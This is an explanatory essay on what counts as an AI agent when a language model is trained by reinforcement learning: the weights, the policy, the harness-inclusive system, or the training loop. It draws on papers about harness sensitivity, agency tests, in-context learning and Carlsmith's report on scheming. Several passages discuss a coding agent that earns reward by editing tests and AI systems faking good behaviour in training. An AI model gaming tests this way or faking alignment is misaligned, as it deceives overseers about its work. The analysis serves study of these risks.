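# The unit that training optimizes as the boundary of an AI agent

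## Three candidates for the agent, and one training update that involves them all

In artificial intelligence, an agent is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Older examples are simple, such as a program that plays a board game or a robot arm that sorts parts. In the 2020s, the word came to usually mean a large language model (a neural network that produces text) together with software that lets the model run commands, search the web or edit files. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. They let the agent attempt a task many times, give each attempt a number called the reward, and adjust the network to make the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely.

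Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by changing the numbers inside a network. The network's choices make an attempt succeed or fail. A program around the network feeds it text, carries out its commands and ends the attempt, and the grader scores what they all produce together. Three different things here could be described as what training optimizes, which is a problem for the proposal to draw the agent's boundary around whatever training optimizes.

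The smallest candidate is the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Someone would choose them because ordinary training changes nothing else, and only the weights carry what it taught into the next task. The second candidate is the policy, the mapping from the text in front of the model to probabilities over what it does next. Someone would choose it because it selects the actions, which is where reward has its effect. The third is the system, which consists of the model, its tools, and its harness, the program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. Someone would choose the system because the grader scores its results and users never deal with anything smaller.

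Reinforcement learning theory does not fix the boundary of the agent. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the agent as the "learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside it. As a working rule, whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. By the same rule, a harness would be outside the agent, since the model can only send it requests. But the chapter also allows the boundary to vary with the purpose. In an exercise about driving, readers consider whether the driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, torques on the tires or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. The choice of states, actions and rewards determines the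 boundary. For a language model, the actions could be single words, tool calls or finished answers.

### The quantity that training raises

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, write down an objective in which all three candidates appear:

J(θ, h) = E[ R(x, τ) ], with x drawn from P and τ drawn from π(· | x; θ, h)

θ stands for the weights and h for the harness, which here includes the system instructions, tool descriptions, context management (the context is the text in front of the model), the code that parses and executes commands, and the stopping rule. A task x comes from a collection of tasks P. The trajectory τ is the full record of one attempt at the task: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and what the tools returned. Because the model samples its output at random, the same task can produce many trajectories, and π(· | x; θ, h) gives the probability of each when weights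 θ run inside harness h. R is the reward, a number between 0 and 1 from a program that checks the result. E is the average over tasks and trajectories. If the reward is always 0 or 1, J is the system's success rate.

Ordinary training raises J by changing only θ. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) states the usual set-up as a maximum over θ, so the harness helps produce the result but stays frozen during training. Some methods from 2026 also search for a better h.

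Two papers use the word "policy" slightly differently, and the difference matters later. Kim and colleagues attach both θ and h to π and call the result the policy. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CoHARL*, use the same J but reserve "policy" for the model and treat the harness as a separate ingredient of each attempt. The mathematics is the same, but the narrower usage has the advantage of leaving a separate word, "system", for the model and harness together.

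### One update by hand

In this example, the same weights attempt to fix one bug in a code repository four times, in the same harness. After each attempt, the grader runs the repository's tests and returns a reward. The four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus that mean, which gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) because it compares attempts within a group. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) calls it the predominant algorithm in recent work on training agents. That paper's version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 here and would turn the advantages into +1 and −1 without changing their signs. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes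 that division because it biases the optimization, and *CoHARL* also omits it.

The training program now works out a direction g in which to move the weights:

g = (1/L) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log p(aᵢₜ | Hᵢₜ; θ)

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i. Each aᵢₜ is a token (a word or a piece of one) that the model generated in that attempt, and Hᵢₜ is all the text before it. L is the total number of tokens generated in the four attempts. The term ∇ log p is the direction in weight space that raises the log probability of that token fastest. A small step along g is one gradient update. The objective in *CoHARL* also limits how far any token's probability may move, but this limit has no effect at the first step after the attempts, so the direction of that step is still g.

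One of the two successful attempts is 600 tokens long. The model generated 200 of them, including some reasoning, a command to open a file, an edit and a command to run the tests. Tools returned the other 400, mostly file contents and error messages. The reward of 1 scores the repaired repository, and the repair is the result of all 600 tokens, since the model could hardly have written the edit without seeing the file. But the sum includes only the model's 200 tokens, each with a factor of +0.5/L. The other 400 appear only inside H, as text that the model's next token depended on. Their wording does not depend on θ, and OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* shows that such terms have a gradient of zero. The harness assembled every H, parsed every command and ended the attempt, but the update changes only θ, not the harness's code or the tools.

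Kim and colleagues use a cruder rule than GRPO, but their sum also covers only the positions that the model filled. Under their rule, the training program would throw away the two failures and train the model to reproduce the two successes.

All 200 tokens get the same +0.5. If the model opened three irrelevant files before the right one, the update makes those detours a little more probable too. If a search tool happened to put the right file at the top of its list, the model's query gets the credit. The update adjusts the model's weights using a score for the whole system's performance, so a single update can't separate the model's contribution from the tool's. Over many attempts, this kind of luck should mostly average out.

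Subtracting the mean complicates this picture somewhat. Because all four attempts used the same harness, whatever it added equally to each of them cancels, leaving the difference between one set of sampled choices and another. This is a point in favour of the view that the reward measures the policy. But the harness still affects how often the attempts differ in reward. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *CoHARL* gives the probability that a group of K independent attempts is mixed, with both successes and failures, as 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success. With four attempts and p = 0.05, that is about 19%. If a developer fixes a bug in the harness and p rises to 0.10, the probability becomes about 34%. The weights then receive a signal from nearly twice as many groups, although the learning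 rule has not changed.

### Where the candidates coincide and where they separate

For a network that learns the video game Pong, "the weights", "the policy" and "the system" pick out nearly the same thing. The network receives the pixels of the screen and returns the probability of moving the paddle up. A simulator with fixed rules applies the move and draws the next frame. Apart from the random draw of the move, the weights determine the policy. The program between the network and the simulator only passes pixels one way and moves the other, and nobody would call it part of the player. The boundary can still be drawn in more than one place. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the theorist Nan Jiang, who pointed out that one could count the random number generator and all the layers of such a network as the agent, or only the last few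 layers. In Pong, no decision about the game depends on this choice.

With a language model, the distinction between the weights and the policy starts to matter. Strictly, the weights and the sampling rule still determine the policy for every text that anyone could put in front of the model. But training rewards the policy only on the texts that one harness builds, and the same weights can behave very differently on others. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) measured this difference in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks in which the harness described the page as a list of named fields: the instruction, the page state and the available actions. They then reversed the order of the fields, keeping the weights, the contents, the rewards and the best action in every situation the same. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations,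 and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Other seemingly harmless changes did less damage. Showing the menu of actions as a list made almost no difference (86.0%), while shifting the codes that stood for the actions lowered success to 57.1%.

The model is small and had practised on a single layout, so a larger model with more varied training may well be more robust. But the experiment shows that we can't infer that an agent will behave the same way just because its weights are the same. Mu and colleagues express this in a formula, where the probability that the agent performs an action, such as clicking a certain button, is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that the harness would translate into that action, given the context that the harness built. The harness therefore affects this probability both before and after the model runs.

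The policy and the system also differ because the harness limits what any policy could achieve. The same paper splits an agent's expected return into a ceiling, which is the best return any policy could get under that harness, minus a mismatch, which is the return lost because the actual policy departs from the best one. Training under a fixed harness changes only the mismatch. If the harness has no tool for running tests, the kind of update worked out above won't add one, and the model can at most learn to guess what the tests would have shown.

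Counting agents is easy in Pong but becomes awkward once several model instances work together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a pair of model layer and harness, and notes that when the model layer contains more than one model, the harness must also decide which of them acts at each step. A developer can also run one set of weights as twenty instances, each with its own instructions and context. Counting by weights then gives one agent, counting by contexts in which something is deciding what to do gives twenty, and counting by graded results may give one again.

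### How practitioners use the words

In May 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, published a glossary called *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. It defines a policy as the behaviour an agent follows, meaning the probability of each possible action in any given situation. That behaviour depends partly on the model's weights and partly on prompts, tools, memory and the execution loop. The glossary states that "A policy is not an agent": the agent is the full system that acts in an environment, and the policy is how that system behaves.

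The same glossary explains that the word "agent" came from reinforcement learning, where it means a function that takes an observation and returns an action. That is nearly a definition of a policy. The two statements are compatible because the word's meaning has shifted, from one that fits the Pong player to one that fits a product with a harness in it.

Most current usage follows the newer meaning. The formula "Agent = Model + Harness" circulates widely, and Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, adds the corollary "If you're not the model, you're the harness." He writes for LangChain, which sells software for building agents, so we would expect him to emphasize the harness. But *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, which makes models, also says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

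Sources agree less on these terms than the slogan suggests. *SIA* (2026) treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms for the fixed code around the model, while Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them. *SIA* also lists the grader among the agent's components. This contradicts the textbook rule from Sutton and Barto, who always place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, counts the model as one component of the harness, so its "harness" means roughly what others mean by "system".

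In the older version of its training library, Prime Intellect, which publishes tools for training models, put the harness in the environment, alongside the task data and the reward function. Its *Overview* still describes that arrangement but marks it as deprecated. In the current documentation, *Environment Hub*, an agent is a combination of a harness, a model and a "runtime policy". The developers moved the harness from the environment to the agent because of which parts are convenient to swap and reuse together, not because the gradient update required it. Sutton and Barto allow for that sort of reason. So practitioners' preference for the system as the agent is good evidence about what engineers build and ship, but rather weak evidence about what training optimizes.

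### What depends on the choice

The choice of boundary affects where we attribute goals. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether something has agency, and with it goals, before choosing a boundary. They adopt an existing four-part account of agency, in which an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each part depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and that nearly all agents allow many plausible boundaries. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

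*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This is a real drawback of the view. The paper proposes looking for a particular class of information processing inside the system instead. That is less helpful with a coding agent, because we would first have to decide what the system includes, which is the question in dispute.

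The choice also has practical consequences. Suppose the coding agent, which is rewarded when the tests pass, sometimes gets its reward by editing the tests. If this tendency belongs to the weights, every product built on them inherits it, and the remedy is more training. If it belongs to the policy in certain contexts, such as those where the test files appear next to the source code, then presenting the repository differently may make it disappear or return. If it belongs to the system, the harness is part of the cause, because it gave the model permission to write to the test files. An engineer can withdraw that permission in a minute, and the cheating stops without any change to the weights. It is much less clear whether this removes anything that deserves to be called a goal.

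Safety tests face the same ambiguity. A test runs particular weights in a particular harness, and its result strictly applies only to that pair. Testers can miss what the system did if they study only the model's words. Anthropic's guidance distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Testing one system can also miss what the same weights would do in another. The Orchestration Traces survey suggests that such differences between systems are common, since most of the training methods it covers use purpose-built environments and then deploy the model in a different runtime.

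Mu and colleagues measured success at web tasks, not safety. But if changing the order of the fields can cut a model's success rate from 85% to 19% on a task it had practised, such changes may well weaken its habit of refusing dangerous requests too. Certifying the weights as safe therefore requires evidence from many harnesses, including some that the developer did not write. Certifying the system takes fewer tests, but the certification no longer applies once somebody edits the harness.

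## A trained policy that no longer learns: is the agent the policy or the process that trained it?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws the agent's boundary around the training process, which usually ends while the weights, the policy and the system remain. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

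Kenton and colleagues use the rock to rule out a rival definition by Orseau and colleagues, under which something is an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by assuming that it pursues an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count things that are optimal by accident. Their own test depends on what the system would do if the world were different.

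### The mouse and the cheese

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the mouse chooses right, it can succeed in two ways. It can go right and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left:

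P(cheese, having chosen right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse with enough practice goes right.

Now suppose somebody moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and going left succeeds with probability 0.70. A mouse that is still learning eventually switches to the left and again finds the cheese 70% of the time. A frozen mouse, whose habits no longer change with experience, keeps going right and finds it 30% of the time. Before the move, the two mice behaved identically.

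Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens in one round from the rules that govern it. The mouse's choice, position and utility are ordinary variables, and each has a "mechanism variable" that sets the rule behind it. For the choice, this is the mouse's decision rule, for the position it is the chance of slipping, and for the utility it is where the cheese tends to be. A mechanism intervention changes one of these rules in every round, which gives a learner time to notice and respond. If an experimenter instead lifts the mouse onto the left square in a single round, the mouse can't adapt, because the next round is back to normal. The test for agency is whether the decision rule responds when an experimenter changes another mechanism and holds the rest fixed.

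The same experiments can also identify the mouse's goal. Its decision rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. If the chance of going where it chose fell to 0.25, its best way of reaching the right-hand square would be to aim left. But if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, so position is only a means. Getting cheese counts as a goal in itself, because the mouse's rule responds to changes in where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on getting it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which real learners only approximate.

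### What the test says about a trained model

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about such a heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but say the learned policy generally is not one, because it is frozen after training.

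For the coding agent of the previous section, this means that the agent is the whole loop of attempts, grading and gradient updates, because the loop would have produced different weights if a command had done something different during training. This is a problem for identifying the agent with what training optimizes, since the loop does the optimizing. The loop has also usually ended by the time the trained policy can affect a customer's files.

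Still, leaving out the creation process can hide how a policy is adapted to influence users, as Kenton and colleagues show with a content recommender. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to shift its users' opinions if it maximizes clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks. But developers commonly fit the user model to data on past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would differ, and so would the user model and the policy trained with it. The policy is thus adapted to how recommendations change people, even if the deployed recommender no longer learns. Kenton and colleagues take this adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence.

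The harder problem is deciding how much of the creation process to include. The thermostat passes the test only if its designers are included. A language model also has designers, who would choose other tasks or repair the reward if the results disappointed them, and including them makes the company the adaptive system. Even the rock passes if we include a plumber who picked it to fit the pipe. We can use the test to check whether a given collection of things adapts, but we have to choose the collection first.

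### How many agents there are

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the number of agents their procedure finds can depend on how much detail the modeller includes. One of their examples is actor-critic learning, a common design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. In their model, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate comes to the actual reward. A change in how actions affect the surroundings alters the critic's rule directly but alters the actor's rule only through the critic. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different goals. If the modeller leaves out the details of the critic, it finds a single agent pursuing reward.

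According to Kenton and colleagues, both descriptions are correct, but not every description is. One incorrect description, though it may seem reasonable, treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. It would lead to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Applying the test to the actor as well prevents this mistake.

The procedure fails when agents share a utility, because it assigns decisions that respond to the same utility to the same agent. In an assistance game, for example, a human and a robot are both rewarded for satisfying the human's preferences, which the robot has to work out by watching the human. The procedure therefore merges the human and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect. The game violates one of their assumptions, and they hope that later work will distinguish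 between agents that have a common goal. Until then, a shared reward is poor evidence of a single agent, including when developers train several models on one team score.

The choice of variables can even change which one counts as the decision and which as the goal. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. In a model that includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes its goal. This is close to the view of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on the observer's frame. But once two researchers agree on the variables, they can settle the rest by experiment.

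### Turner's case for saying "policy"

Another option is to stop calling a trained policy an agent until someone has shown that it is one, as Turner (2023) recommends in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*. Turner thinks that most of the risk of human extinction from AI comes from agentic systems, and wants to know which kinds of training produce them. Researchers who call every trained policy an agent assume the answer before looking. The usage also doesn't rest on any finding about neural networks, since researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, before deep learning. "Policy" is a neutral word because it leaves open how the network arrives at its outputs.

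Turner looks for evidence that reinforcement learning produces planning and the pursuit of goals. He counts it as weak evidence that reinforcement learning works well on games and robotics, which seem to require autonomy, and that in many versions of it the policy's current behaviour determines the data it trains on next. He gives more weight to the fact that humans and other animals seem to learn in a similar way. On balance, he leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines a network's existing abilities into goal pursuit. He would call a policy's computation agentic if it planned towards an internally represented goal. That is a stricter standard than the adaptation test, which a mouse can pass by trial and error without planning.

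A reviewer commenting below Turner's post thinks Turner has a valid point but takes it too far. The reviewer defines an agent as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal and carries out the plans. The learning algorithm together with its training fits this definition better than the policy does. It learns about the environment, its plan is the policy, and deployment carries out the plan. The fit is better still if learning continues during use. For the policy alone, the reviewer says the question is whether it can do reinforcement learning in context, that is, learn from the results of its actions while they are in its input and its weights stay the same. The reviewer considers this far from obvious. Turner's advice about words is sound either way, but experiments can address the question about the policy.

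### Whether a frozen language model adapts

Frozen weights alone probably don't determine whether the agent is the policy or the process that trained it. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues analyse a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. The program's code never changes, but its choice in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. Its behaviour therefore responds to a change in the payouts, and it counts as an agent under their procedure. The same reasoning applies to a language model with its earlier attempts in context. The weights correspond to the program's code, and the context corresponds to its record of past rounds, which a thermostat lacks.

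*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) traces the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to work by Laskin and colleagues in 2022. Song, Moeini and colleagues claimed in *Reward Is Enough* (2025) that ordinary language models can do this kind of learning. They gave the model a numerical reward after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and their rewards. As this record grew, the model got better at arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, competition mathematics and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

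Getting better with practice doesn't prove that the rewards were responsible. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up but altered the rewards. In one condition, they flipped them so that the best attempts had the lowest scores. A reinforcement learner should then do worse than one with no record of earlier attempts. The model (Qwen-3.5-9B) still did far better than it did without a record on two sets of coding problems and on ScienceWorld. On the coding problems, it did only slightly worse than with true rewards. Leaving the rewards out made almost no difference.

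Instead, the model seems to imitate the attempts it is shown. When Kwon and colleagues gave it a coding problem alone, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. When they showed it those attempts without rewards, the figure rose to 34.3%. Adding true rewards shifted the copying only slightly toward better attempts. The share of samples that reproduced the worst attempt fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, and the share that reproduced the best rose from 1.8% to 3.0%.

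Six small and mid-sized models were also tested with a fixed record of attempts. True rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and no record at all in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. This result is the weakest part of the evidence. The record helped in only 147 combinations. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would do best in at least a third of those 147 by chance. They did best in fewer than a tenth, so ties were probably common, and a tie can't show whether the model would have used the reward on a harder problem.

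A system can find out that the world has changed without receiving a numerical reward. The adaptation test doesn't require one, and Kenton and colleagues note that we can simply tell a human about the change. The test does require that the effects of actions change. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) sets a similar standard for large models. The evidence should show that behaviour changes after a shift in the environment while the weights stay fixed. Otherwise, success may come from following instructions or from finding a near duplicate of the task in memory.

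The experiment most like the mouse example is in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). It tested Centaur, a language model meant to stand in for human participants in psychology experiments, by having it choose repeatedly between two options. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. On average Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had stopped paying, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. Centaur's developers built it to imitate people rather than to win, so the result is weak evidence about other models. But *AdaExploreBench* (2026) found a related weakness in agents when the rules of their environment changed partway through. In 17.7% of episodes, the agents noticed that new factors had replaced old ones but missed that the effect of a remaining factor had reversed, which is the kind of change that moving the cheese makes.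 The opposite pattern occurred in 4.1% of episodes.

The best evidence that frozen models can adapt comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took tasks that a model solves by typing commands into a computer, and had another model examine successful attempts for hidden assumptions, such as that a certain folder is writable. Then they broke one of the assumptions, for example by making the folder read-only, and left the instructions and the grader unchanged. They kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed on it and a revised one succeeded, so a model that could only repeat the original solution would score zero.

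On the largest of their three task sets, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 78.6% to 29.4%. The average over seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because Singh and colleagues used it to check which changed tasks were solvable, but Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 74.7% and 74.2% without it. Some of these successes may come from approaches that never relied on the broken assumption, but the better models still seem to do what the frozen mouse cannot. When Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, the models recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what has gone wrong. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had failed, or gave up early.

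So the general rule that a frozen policy doesn't adapt is too strong for current language models, although many of them adapt badly. The system that adapts consists of the weights and a context that records what happened. If the harness deletes that record, the next attempt starts from the old assumptions. On this evidence, the weights alone are more like the thermostat, and the answer to the reviewer's question about the policy depends on the model, the harness and the kind of change.

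Training also influences how well a model adapts later. Singh and colleagues found that models trained on changed environments coped better with changes they had not practised. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared 14 ways of learning from experience during use, by keeping it in the context, updating the weights or both. It suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use retained experience. The training process and the policy are therefore not strict alternatives, because a process that adapts can produce a policy that also adapts, over a shorter period and in a different way.

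### Why a policy's history might matter

Some policies don't adapt at all once they are frozen. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, still counts them as agents if they learned their behaviour in the right way. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, which requires learning. For example, a bird's visual system might enter a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state goes along with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state has then become a belief that pellets are there, and the bird pecks because of what it believes.

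Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should have this special role, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin admits that there is more to say. His first answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

Butlin also finds Dretske's conditions too weak, because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them without pursuing any goal. It learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched the pattern that goes with pictures of pandas. But its answers had no effect on which picture came next, and its training corrected each answer separately. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system comes to produce outputs because they help bring reward later. A network that learned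 to play Atari games meets this condition, since it can learn to pass up points now to reach a position worth more. The coding agent meets it too. The command that opened the right file earned no reward by itself, and training reinforced it because the tests passed later.

Butlin could agree with Kenton and colleagues on every fact about a frozen Atari player and still disagree with them about whether it is an agent. For Butlin, an output is an action because of how it came about, and freezing the network doesn't change that. The two accounts also differ on the gridworld mouse. Butlin says that systems that solve bandit problems are generally not agents, because their choices don't affect the situation they face next. The mouse starts every round in the middle square, whatever it did before, so even the mouse that learns probably wouldn't be an agent on his account.

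The obvious objection is that a duplicate with no history would behave identically. Suppose a faulty disk happened to fill up with numbers that match a trained model's weights. A model running on those numbers in the same harness would fix the same bugs and tamper with the same tests. Philosophers discuss a human version called the swampman, a perfect replica of an adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts the consequence that the swampman would not immediately be an agent.

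Butlin denies agency to a chance duplicate of an agent, which will never turn up, but also to a network that learned to mimic an agent by supervised learning, and such networks are easy to make. Suppose two copies of one model are trained with Kim and colleagues' rule, which uses only successful attempts. One copy attempts the tasks and trains on its own successes. The other attempts nothing and trains on the first copy's successes in the same order. Both receive the same updates and end up with the same weights. It is a serious objection to Butlin's account that it makes the first copy an agent and apparently not the second.

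In return, Butlin gets a standard of success. A heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Similarly, a system's actions can succeed or fail at bringing reward because of its history of reinforcement learning, and on his view, to have a goal is to be subject to this kind of standard. He also argues that theories based on what happens inside a system when it acts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither reasons much before responding.

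This is a reasonable account of what a behaviour is for. It is less useful for deciding whether to give a model access to a repository, because the original and the duplicate would do the same damage. For that decision, a model's training history is useful as evidence. If a model earned reward whenever the tests passed, there is good reason to check whether it edits tests, even if nobody has seen it do so. The same check would be worth running on the duplicate, but nobody would know to run it without the history.

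A definition in terms of present abilities avoids the problem of the duplicates. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), published in *Mind & Language*, gives such a definition, in which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. If a trained network has this ability, an exact copy has it too, however the copy came about. Someone who cares about learning can also take such abilities into account. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search ahead through a model of their environment can also do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A success rate on changed tasks can't establish that a language model searches ahead in this way, because it could also recover by trying familiar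 commands until one worked.

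## A daily prisoner's dilemma: where the rewarded stretch of behaviour ends

The gridworld mouse's actions in one round can't help or hurt it in the next, but most agents are less isolated. A coding agent leaves files behind, and a news recommender changes the readers it will serve tomorrow. Anyone who treats the policy as the agent also has to say which later rewards an action can earn. The usual limit is the episode, the stretch of behaviour after which the training program gives a reward. But designers choose what counts as an episode, and their choice doesn't guarantee that the effects of training stop at the episode's end.

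Joe Carlsmith gives a simple example in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. A learner faces the same choice every day, and its designers call each day an episode. It can defect and get a reward of 1, or cooperate and get nothing, in which case the next day's learner gets 10. This is like the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Here the two players are the same learner on successive days.

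Defecting today earns the learner 1 more than cooperating, whatever it did yesterday. If it cooperated yesterday, it gets 11 for defecting today and 10 for cooperating, and if it defected yesterday, it gets 1 or 0. Yet a learner that always cooperates earns 10 a day from the second day on, while one that always defects earns 1. If it cooperates with probability c every day, its long-run daily average is 10c + (1 − c), or 1 + 9c. Raising c by 0.1 therefore lowers the expected reward on the day itself by 0.1 but raises the long-run daily average by 0.9. Whether training raises or lowers c indicates how far ahead it optimizes reward.

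### Policy gradients learn to defect

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran the experiment with smaller payoffs:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains 1/2 in the current round and loses 1 in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −1/2. The learner could not observe its previous move, and its discount factor was zero, so the algorithm gave no weight to rewards in later rounds.

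Krueger and colleagues wanted the learners to defect. Like Kenton and colleagues, they had recommenders in mind. A recommender can make its users easier to predict by changing them, and a short-sighted learner should have no reason to do that. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance. They call it revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. In their experiment the incentive to cooperate was always present, and they tested which algorithms would reveal it.

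The first algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple relative of the GRPO update worked out earlier for the coding agent. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. Policies trained this way almost always learned to defect.

Carlsmith says he is still a bit confused about why this has to happen. Suppose a learner cooperates half the time and doesn't know what it did yesterday. It expects a reward of about 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting. On a day after it cooperated, it gets far more than that, and Carlsmith wonders whether the surprise might strengthen the policy that led to the good day.

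In this simple case, the extra 10 doesn't push the learner towards cooperation on average. The update multiplies today's reward by the direction that makes today's action more likely, and the extra 10 arrives whichever action the learner takes today. If the learner cooperates half the time, the bonus strengthens cooperation and defection equally often and by the same amount. If it cooperates more than half the time, the bonus strengthens cooperation more often but in smaller steps, so the effects still cancel on average. The extra 1 for defecting doesn't cancel, so training favours defection. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes.

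### Q-learning can cooperate by accident

Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, here by averaging the rewards the learner had received for it. The learner picked an action at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise took the one with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, often in 80 to 90% of rounds, even though the discount factor was again zero and the method looks as short-sighted as REINFORCE. In the other 20 runs it learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues still saw persistent cooperation when they extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

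This can happen because an average includes all the rewards that came with an action, whether or not the action caused them. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. The reward for cooperating is 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so an average of −0.07 means about 7% of cooperative rounds followed a defection. The reward for defecting is 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, so the same average means about 57% of defections followed another defection. Since defections made up only a small share of all rounds, they must have come in streaks.

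The first defection in a streak earns a high reward, which can push the estimate for defecting above the estimate for cooperating. The learner then keeps defecting, getting −1/2 each time, until the estimate for defecting drops and it goes back to cooperating. Together, the 7% and the 43% imply cooperation in about 86% of rounds, which fits what Krueger and colleagues observed.

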